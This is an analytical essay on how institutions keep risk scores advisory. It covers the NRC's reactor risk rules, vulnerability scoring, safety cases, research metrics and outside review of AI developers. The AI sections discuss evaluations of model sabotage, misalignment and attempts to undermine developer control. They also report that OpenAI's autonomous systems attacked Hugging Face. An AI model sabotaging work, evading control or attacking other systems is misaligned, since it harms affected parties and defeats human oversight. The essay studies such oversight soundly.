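Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Regulators had worried most about the sudden break of a very large pipe, but the Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk. The accident revived the method, mainly because the study had identified the kinds of failure that occurred. A single accident provided little evidence about whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was correct.

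### From safety goals to a working rule

The NRC's plan after Three Mile Island called for a general approach to acceptable risk, including numerical goals where possible (NRC's *Task V.A*). The NRC issued a first version of this approach in 1983 and a final one in 1986. Its numerical goals were for reactors to add no more than 0.1 per cent to people's other risks of death. For example, if a person's chance of dying in any kind of accident is about one in 2,000 a year, a nearby reactor should add no more than one in two million.

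Nobody can measure such a small addition, so the staff use core damage frequency as a stand-in for the risk of cancer deaths. For the risk of sudden deaths, they use the frequency of large, early releases of radioactive material. When the staff revised the policy years later, the NRC told them to state that the goals were "goals" and not limits.

The staff still used risk assessment unevenly, and a complaint from the NRC's independent advisory committee led to an internal review (NRC, 1994). The following year, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (NRC, 1995) set a general policy that staff should use risk assessment more, as far as the methods and data allowed, but as a complement to traditional engineering rules.

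The NRC turned this policy into a procedure in 1998 with Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers requests from plant owners to change the terms of their licences. In the current version, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a change has to satisfy five principles:

- It meets existing regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
- It is consistent with *defence in depth*, the use of several layers of protection. These are a robust plant, systems that prevent core damage, a containment building that holds in radioactive material, and measures such as evacuation.
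- It keeps sufficient safety margins, so that equipment can withstand more than engineers expect it to face.
- Any increase in risk is small.
- The owner monitors the effects afterwards.

Only the fourth principle depends directly on the calculated number. Defence in depth is included partly because the calculation leaves things out, and several layers of protection may still keep people safe from a failure that nobody foresaw.

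For the fourth principle, the guide sorts requests into bands:

| Calculated increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | What the NRC does |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the request, usually without needing the plant's total |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

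A matching set of bands for large early releases has lines ten times lower. The NRC calls its lines "intentionally blurry to indicate that the NRC has discretion" and the figures "indicative values only". It reviews a request more intensively the closer the result is to a line. An owner can also argue that a request belongs in a lower band than the one its number falls in, for example because the calculation leaves out a benefit.

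### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner of the invented plant wants to test the valves that let in emergency cooling water every three years instead of every year. Assume that stuck valves cause all the failures of emergency cooling. A valve sticks without anyone noticing until the next test, so tripling the time between tests triples the chance that the valves are stuck when the plant needs them, from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The accident path that starts with a leaking pipe now has a frequency of

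0.002 × 0.003 = 0.000006

which is 4 in a million higher than before. The plant's total rises from 7 to 11 in a million, far below 1 in 10,000, so the request falls in the middle band and the staff will consider it.

They would also look at the other principles. If one crew services every valve on the same day, a single mistake could disable them all, which weakens defence in depth. The safety margin could also be too thin, because valve motors with plenty of spare force after one year might not have it after three, when dirt and corrosion have built up.

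The guide also asks owners to consider three kinds of uncertainty. The first is in the inputs. If valves stick three times as often as the owner estimates, the increase is 12 in a million, which is over the upper line. The second is in the model, which assumes that valves stick at a steady rate, although a valve that nobody has moved for two years may start to stick faster. The third is in what the calculation omits. For example, managers who need fewer tests might cut maintenance staff, and the NRC accepts that nobody can yet calculate how an organisation's performance affects the risk.

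With tests every two years, the increase would be 2 in a million, or 6 in a million at the higher rate of sticking, and both are in the middle band. The staff might approve that if crews tested half the valves each year and went back to testing all of them yearly if too many stuck. The calculation would have changed the outcome. But the staff could explain their decision in terms of valves and crews, and failing any other principle could have stopped the request, so on paper, at least, the score has not displaced their judgment.

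### How well it has worked

It is hard to tell how often the staff depart from the number. Owners know the bands and have little reason to prepare an expensive request that the NRC "would not normally" consider. Much of the number's influence therefore probably comes from discouraging requests, which a study of approvals near the lines would miss.

Critics have long worried that risk numbers would gain too much influence over regulators' decisions. In the 1980s, people who commented on the NRC's severe accident policy said it relied too much on risk assessment, especially alongside the safety goals, and the NRC revised the text in response. The 1995 policy gave critics further grounds for concern because it told staff to use risk assessment more and to use it to remove "unnecessary conservatism". It also allowed staff to add requirements where the calculations supported them. The policy had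 not changed when the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) examined it.

In the best-known failure of judgment under this system, NRC staff let a reactor keep running even though their own risk estimate was above the level the agency generally accepted. In late 2001, they suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year, but then let it run until February. Soon afterwards, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the risk estimate had been flawed and too low. The staff had used the guidance for licence changes and mostly hadn't documented how they applied it. Even with the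 low estimate, a strict cut-off would have closed the plant sooner.

Supporters of nuclear power complain less about the NRC's risk number than about its other requirements. If a calculation shows that a test or a backup system barely affects the risk, they ask why owners should keep paying for it. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has promised to strip out "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", and Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* reports an estimate that the agency's proposals could save as much as $1.86 billion. The complaint is partly justified, because money spent on a useless test could pay for something better, and expensive nuclear power can mean more pollution from other sources. But the calculation can't show that a layer of protection is useless against accidents it leaves out.

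### The rewrite since May 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite all its regulations within 18 months. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* criticizes the agency for guarding against "the most remote risks" without regard for the cost. It calls for staff cuts, fixed licensing deadlines and, where feasible, "determinate and data-backed thresholds". Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, said in E&E News' *Trump forces showdown over nuclear regulation* that the orders "do not undermine safety" because they leave the safety threshold unchanged. But the determinate thresholds the order calls for are nearly the opposite of intentionally blurry ones.

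Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the NRC published the main proposal in July 2026, in a 553-page document. Draft guidance would sort the events that can start an accident by frequency. Plants would have to use cautious methods to show that they can handle any event with a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000. They could use realistic assumptions for events with a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and they generally wouldn't have to assess anything rarer.

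The thresholds account for uncertainty, because for the first two groups the NRC would compare them with the upper end of the estimated range. An event with a best estimate of one in three million would still count if the upper end were one in 500,000. But with about 100 reactors running, an event with a frequency of one in a million per reactor per year would happen about once in 10,000 years, so no operating record could confirm that engineers had put it on the correct side of the threshold.

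Owners can already make some changes without asking the NRC, and the proposal would let them use calculated risk to justify more. Each change would have to increase core damage frequency by less than 1 in 2 million a year, and the plant's total would have to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Under this rule, the owner of the invented plant could stretch its yearly valve tests to just under 15 months. If only those two limits applied, the owner could make more than 180 changes of the largest permitted size before reaching the limit on the total.

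The owner would also have to show that defence in depth and safety margins remained adequate. In its letter *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC, supports the proposal overall but notes that the draft gives detailed instructions on the numbers and little guidance on judging defence in depth and safety margins. NRC staff currently check that judgment when they review each request. The committee wants early audits of the changes that owners approve themselves. It also warns that the breadth and speed of the rewrite could produce contradictions.

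The imbalance could displace judgment without anyone intending it. An engineer who has to meet a precise limit and also write a paragraph on "how safety margins are maintained" will probably spend most of her time on the limit. The existing guide partly addresses this. Its lines are firm when an owner approves its own changes, and an owner with results over a line has to go to the NRC. This is sensible because approximate lines are safe only when the person applying them doesn't profit from a generous reading.

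ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) reports that the NRC also wants to eliminate the 50-year-old principle that plants should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. Without it, plants would only have to meet the limit, and nobody would have to ask whether they could reasonably do better.

By late October the NRC had finalised its first major change to the reactor rules, which lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). The NRC's chairman conceded that some other rules would miss the deadline but denied rushing, POWER Magazine reported. In November the agency also limited its advisory committee's work to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC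 Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman welcomed the change. The committee should still review new reactor designs, but routine cases may get less outside scrutiny as owners gain more freedom to approve their own changes.

### What AI developers could borrow

An AI company could adopt the NRC's structure fairly easily. A model that scored 58 on a hazard test, just under the limit of 60, would still have to pass separate checks, such as whether filters would stop a dangerous answer and whether staff would notice misuse in time to act. The company would publish the uncertainty range around the 58, and a score so close to the limit would lead to a closer review. Because the company approves its own releases, it would treat 60 as a firm limit and ask an outside body for any exception, though few countries have a body with the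 power to refuse.

The calculation itself is much harder to apply to AI. Engineers have counted failures of reactor pumps and valves for decades, but a language model has no comparable parts. Anthropic's estimate for new biological weapons multiplies probabilities along a path, as the NRC's method does, but its inputs are judgments, and the top of its range is 400 times the bottom. Attackers, unlike earthquakes, also search for the weakest path through the tree. Safeguards may also fail together, because a trick that gets past a model's training may get past the filter too.

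The advisory committee raised a milder form of this problem about new types of reactor. The draft guidance assumes that any plant that meets the main licensing rules has adequate defence in depth. The committee replied that those rules grew out of experience with the weaknesses of large water-cooled reactors, so meeting them might not be enough for designs with different weaknesses and little operating history. AI models have even less operating history, and developers replace them within months. For now, an AI company would probably learn more from drawing the tree and looking for paths with only one safeguard than from multiplying the numbers along its branches.

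## Which procedures keep a score advisory?

The NRC limits the influence of its risk number by requiring plant owners to satisfy four other principles. Other institutions have replaced a score with questions, required a written argument, banned a number from some decisions, or let outsiders check the score. Each procedure makes some of the steps by which a score goes from advice to decision harder, but not others.

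### Questions instead of a total

Software makers and researchers disclose tens of thousands of security flaws a year, far more than any organisation can fix at once. Since 2005, security teams have ranked flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 that an association of security teams called FIRST maintains. An analyst answers multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a number. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet easily take full control of a machine scores

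impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87

ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

total ≈ 9.76, which the rules round up to 9.8.

The four fractions in the second line represent an attack that works over a network, is simple, and requires neither an account nor a mistake by a user. An attack that does the same damage but requires the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine scores 7.8.

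FIRST warns in its guide that this basic score measures severity, not risk. The score leaves out whether anyone is using the flaw and how much the affected machine matters, such as whether it runs a hospital's drug pumps. CVSS has optional parts for such facts, but most people read only the basic score. Rule-makers adopted it anyway, and the payment card industry's security standard fails a company if an outside scan finds a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks, has reported that attackers had used fewer than 4 per cent of known flaws. A team that works down the list from the highest score will spend most of its time on flaws that nobody attacks.

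Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University criticised both the formula and its use as a measure of risk in 2018. The next year they proposed a decision tree, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, whose initials, SSVC, are CVSS backwards. CISA issued its own version in 2022, with four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, has someone only published a way to do it, or neither?
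- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?
- How much would a break-in harm the organisation's essential work and the public (low, medium or high)?

The four questions have 3, 2, 2 and 3 possible answers, which makes 36 combinations. Each combination leads to one of four instructions, which are, in order of urgency, "Track" (fix it on the normal schedule), "Track*", "Attend" and "Act" (tell the leadership and fix it as soon as possible). An unexploited 9.8 flaw on the canteen screen gets "Track". The 7.8 flaw gets "Act" if criminals are already using it to take over the hospital's drug pumps, even though they cannot automate the attack.

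The answers determine the instruction, so the tree gives the analyst no more freedom. But she can defend the result by talking about the pumps and the criminals, and a colleague who disagrees can dispute a particular answer. CISA now publishes answers to the first three questions for many new flaws and leaves the fourth to each organisation, which knows what its machines are for. This makes it harder for people far from the case to act on a bare number.

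There is less evidence for the tree than its adoption suggests. In a small pilot run by its designers, analysts agreed well on whether a flaw was being exploited but poorly on how it would affect safety or an organisation's work. Nobody seems to have compared break-ins at organisations that use the tree with break-ins at those that use scores. The tree can also fail if a hurried team marks every machine "medium" and decides from the other three answers alone.

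### Arguing the case in writing

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writer states a main claim, splits it into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each and explains why the evidence supports it. Britain formally adopted the method for nuclear regulation in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It extended the method to oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people.

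The company with the hazard test could claim that selling its model won't help an amateur make a pathogen. That claim might rest on three smaller ones: that the model is bad at laboratory troubleshooting, that filters stop most dangerous requests, and that staff would notice someone who kept trying. A score of 58 is evidence only for the first, and the writer has to explain why written questions reveal anything about laboratory work. A good score needs as much explaining as a bad one, but a policy that requires reasons only for overrides lets staff accept either without explanation.

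The best-known failure involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and reached a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet less than two years earlier, working with a Ministry of Defence team and with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

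Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that this safety case had been the best chance to catch a design flaw that had been in the aircraft for years. He called the work "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left over 40 per cent of the hazards open and over 30 per cent unclassified, and had not made this clear to its customer. QinetiQ approved work that it should have questioned. The documents listed a fire hazard in the relevant part of the aircraft, but the people involved had treated such a fire as improbable. Most of them assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some thirty years.

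So a document that consists entirely of reasons can become a formality when its writers already know the conclusion. The engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases because someone asked to argue that a system is safe will mostly look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written by the people who run the equipment, and wanted to rename them "risk cases".

AI researchers took up the method when *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use it to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic published something close to a safety case the following year, a pilot report arguing that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was very low. METR (2025) reviewed that report with access to an unredacted draft. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report sets out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims.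 One of them, that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", is supported by four smaller claims. These draw on experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately trained models badly, a look at the actual training, and tests of the finished models. Each of the four supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so a reader can ask whether they are independent enough to add up to "very unlikely".

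Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that most AI safety cases are safety cases only in name. In other industries, people start the case when they start the design and revise it until the system is scrapped. AI developers have mostly written theirs at the end, to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, and a clean test is only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues call the likely result "paper safety", a document written to justify what the company has already built.

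OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published six months later, addresses part of this objection. The company wants structured safety documents before anyone continues a large run of reinforcement learning, so the safety argument would be made during development. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because the way new abilities emerge in AI models makes the argument harder to build than in aviation.

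Another proposal is for someone to write a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, for a regulator to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The objection is fair about the term's history, but it doesn't address Leveson's worry. Someone paid to look for open hazards might well have found those in the Nimrod.

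A written case at least gives critics reasoning they can dispute. METR accepted Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion about automated research, but for other reasons, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A reviewer who received only the words "very low" could not have judged the argument separately from the conclusion. No controlled study compares accidents with and without safety cases, and one would be hard to run.

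### Keeping a number out of a decision

Universities have tried to ban journal impact factors from certain decisions and keep them for others. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year. Librarians could use it to choose subscriptions, but committees began using it to judge scientists. The average is a poor measure of any one article. If a journal publishes ten papers, and one gets 91 citations while the other nine get one each, its impact factor is 10, and a committee that relies on it will overrate nine of the ten papers.

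The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which a group of editors and publishers drafted in December 2012, tells institutions not to use journal-based metrics as a substitute measure of an article's quality, or in hiring, promotion and funding decisions. The Leiden Manifesto, by Diana Hicks and colleagues in *Nature* in 2015, is less strict. Its first principle is that "quantitative evaluation should support qualitative, expert assessment". It also calls for regular review of the indicators and warns against false precision, such as reporting impact factors to three decimal places. The San Francisco rule bars people from using a score for a purpose it wasn't made for, as Dutch officials did when they passed on their risk scores.

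More than 20,000 people and organisations have signed the San Francisco declaration, but signing takes little effort. In 2019 Erin McKiernan and colleagues examined the promotion rules of a sample of American and Canadian universities. Forty per cent of the research-intensive universities mentioned the impact factor or something close to it. Of all the universities that mentioned it, 87 per cent supported its use in at least one document, and none prohibited it. A ban is also hard to enforce, because a committee that may not cite an impact factor can still see that a paper appeared in *Nature*.

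When Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would drop the impact factor, more than 150 Dutch academics signed a letter warning that assessment would become more arbitrary. Their argument resembles the case for a public cut-off. A young researcher without powerful friends may do better under a crude measure than under the opinion of a committee that doesn't know her.

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, outside scientists score each grant application from 1 (best) to 9, and NIH converts the panel's average into a percentile. Many of its institutes used to fund nearly every application that scored better than a cut-off called the payline, though staff could make exceptions and some institutes had no payline. In November 2025 NIH told its institutes to stop using paylines. From January 2026, they were to weigh the reviewers' comments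 as a whole along with NIH's priorities, researchers' career stage and the geographic spread of money.

There was a good scientific case for this. Danielle Li and Leila Agha found in 2015 that among more than 130,000 funded grants, those with better scores produced more publications and citations, so scores are informative over a wide range. But when Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers score 25 applications in mock NIH panels, they reported in 2018 that two reviewers of the same application agreed no more than reviewers of different ones. NIH had eventually funded all 25, which makes agreement harder, but a payline has to be drawn among applications this strong, where the difference between the 10th and the 11th percentile is mostly noise.

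In August 2025 President Trump had ordered agencies to have senior appointees review grants, which must advance the president's priorities. The order told those appointees not to defer routinely to other people's recommendations and to use their "independent judgment". Taken alone, that instruction is close to an ideal rule for keeping a score advisory. But many scientists feared that it would let officials refuse well-rated research for political reasons, and that without paylines nobody could show that they had. When an institute had a payline, skipping an application at the 3rd percentile was a visible exception. Grants take years to produce results, so it is too early to know the effect on science.

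NIH's change removed a safeguard and did not require a replacement. A funder that drops its cut-off could still publish its reasons for passing over highly rated applications, or let applicants appeal to someone the administration did not appoint.

### Outsiders who can check

Outside review addresses the risk, left open by safety cases, that the people who write the argument also decide whether it is convincing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company and which chooses some of its directors. The trust can now request an outside review of the Risk Reports, so a review no longer depends only on managers wanting one. It must also approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, and it receives regular briefings. But the company still proposes the reviewers, and its announcement did not specify any consequence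 if a reviewer disagrees.

The terms of a review affect its value. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some methods in response to comments. For the review of automated research published two weeks later, Anthropic could redact material, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. That right is easy to grant and useful, since readers who know that evidence is missing can trust a conclusion less.

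METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies, none of which had the right to approve the report. METR still conceded that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

OpenAI went further in one way, by letting outsiders work inside the company. In September 2026, after the company's autonomous systems attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

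According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward such behaviour and that models have not attempted it during internal use. Testing specific claims suits safety cases, because an outsider can try to show that a particular claim is false. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

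The terms are stricter for what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo something worrying, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it may report a refusal to confirm and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week visit, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's tests of deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff can read the models' unedited reasoning and OpenAI's safety-case documents, though Transluce says this access is not "employee-like". They take no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves each member of the team. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.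 It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the strongest ones, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

Other researchers made the same complaint. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the access over time. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI started the programme voluntarily, but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. Goodfire's part is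 mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and he compares it to contract work.

Even with full access, assessors would have no vote on a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that the idea "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

The best sign that outside reviews can carry some weight is what happened in November 2026. Early that month, Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. METR published its two reports on 5 November. The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on that project, compared the reports' findings with the wording of Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic declared that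 it had. The company had already been moving that way, so METR may not have changed its mind. But outsiders now had enough evidence to hold the company to its own policy, which they had lacked in February.

Two proposals from November 2026 would give governments a part in this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discusses how California should carry out SB 53, its law on frontier models. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. Singer and colleagues support this approach because AI changes too fast for detailed rules, but they say California needs a stronger supply of evaluators and fuller reports of serious incidents. One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers is at OpenAI, which suggests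 that few experts could check these companies and stay independent of them.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI rules, including the lack of independent verification and of any power to stop a release. The committee praises the government's AI Security Institute but says it relies on companies' goodwill. The institute therefore has no guarantee that anyone will act when its view of a model differs from the developer's. The committee still sees a role for numbers. The first gap on its list is the lack of defined risk thresholds, and it wants the government, answerable to parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. Any new British powers would have limited reach, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

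### Several measures, with end dates

In Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco propose "metrics pluralism", the use of several separate measures that each cover one aspect of a system. For a hiring program, one measure might be how well it predicts job performance, another whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and a third whether it works for applicants from other places. When these conflict, someone has to decide openly which matters more. If they are combined into a single total, the weights determine the outcome, as they did when they put one of two invented chatbots ahead of the other.

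Several measures bring a problem of their own. Suppose a company runs five independent tests, and each wrongly flags a safe model 5 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 per cent.

When nearly one in four safe models sets off a false alarm, staff will learn to explain away alarms, including the true ones. A company can also advertise whichever measure makes it look best, and journalists or customers can average the five numbers even if the designers refuse to.

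Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco also want each evaluation framework to expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. Reviewers would look for sudden jumps to near-perfect scores, leading models with nearly identical scores, gains that don't appear in real use, and test questions that have leaked into training data. They would then ask what these problems show about the assumptions behind the test, instead of just writing harder questions. Such a rule would have forced the EPA to defend its 28.50 cutoff every few years. Anthropic made a partial version of this commitment in March 2025, when it promised to re-examine its capability thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

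The proposal has not been tried on AI evaluations, and experience with expiring laws is discouraging. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law, which closed government agencies unless legislators renewed them. About 35 other states followed within five years, but roughly a third of those later repealed or suspended their laws, largely because the reviews took a great deal of time and closed few agencies. A benchmark is easier to retire than an agency because it has no staff to defend it, but renewing it can still become a formality. Changing the test also makes scores from different years impossible to compare, so nobody can say whether this year's models are safer than last year's.

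### Reasons for following a score

Since institutions mostly make officials explain only their departures from a score, the obvious remedy is to make them explain agreement too. In the earlier example of an official weighing blame, a wrong decision either way cost her one unit and a memo half a unit. If only departures needed a memo, she had to be 75 per cent sure that the score was wrong before departing. If both choices need one, the memo costs cancel out:

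(1 − *p*) × 1 + 0.5 < *p* × 1 + 0.5

*p* > 0.5

She can then choose the option she thinks is more likely to be right. But the memo doesn't change the unequal blame, and with penalties of ten to one she still has to be 91 per cent sure.

A memo for every case is a lot of paperwork for a bail judge who decides in a few minutes by telephone. An institution could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of the cases where officials follow the score. That would save most of the effort but remove little of the bias. The expected burden of agreeing would be only 0.05 units, so the judge would still need to be 72.5 per cent sure that the score was wrong before departing from it. The main benefit would be records of decisions that agree with a score, which researchers now lack.

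Nobody seems to have tested equal duties to give reasons in a real institution, but laboratory studies offer some indirect support. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people doing a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their overall performance or accuracy. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people stop and think, for example by having them decide before they saw the computer's advice, reduced their reliance on wrong advice, though participants liked these versions least. An institution could have officials write down a provisional decision and one reason before they see the score.

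If written memos fail to keep a score advisory, it will probably be because officials fill them with stock phrases. An official who agrees with every score can paste "consistent with the file" into each memo. Her reasons may be true and still not be why she agreed with the score, as may also happen with the independent factors that judges must list after *Loomis*.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Step towards displacement that it blocks | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
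|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree in place of a total (SSVC) | People acting on a bare number without its reasons | Weak: wide use, one small pilot on agreement, no data on break-ins | Staff must know what each system is for |
| Safety case | Accepting a good score without explanation | Mixed: decades of use, no controlled comparison, one notorious failure | Months of expert work |
| Barring a number from some decisions | Carrying a score into decisions it was not made for | Moderate that declarations alone change little; weak on what real bans do | Reading time, and more room for favouritism or politics |
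| Outside review | The company's own reading of unclear evidence going unchallenged | Weak but growing: a few reviews in 2025 and 2026 | Access to secrets, and a small pool of independent experts |
| Several measures that nobody combines | One scale and one cut-off hiding conflicts between goals | Argument only | More false alarms and harder comparisons |
| Expiry dates | A score staying in use after it has lost its meaning | Argument for AI; discouraging record for sunset laws | Repeated reviews and broken trends |
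| Equal duty to give reasons | Departing taking more effort than agreeing | None direct; some laboratory support | A memo for every case |
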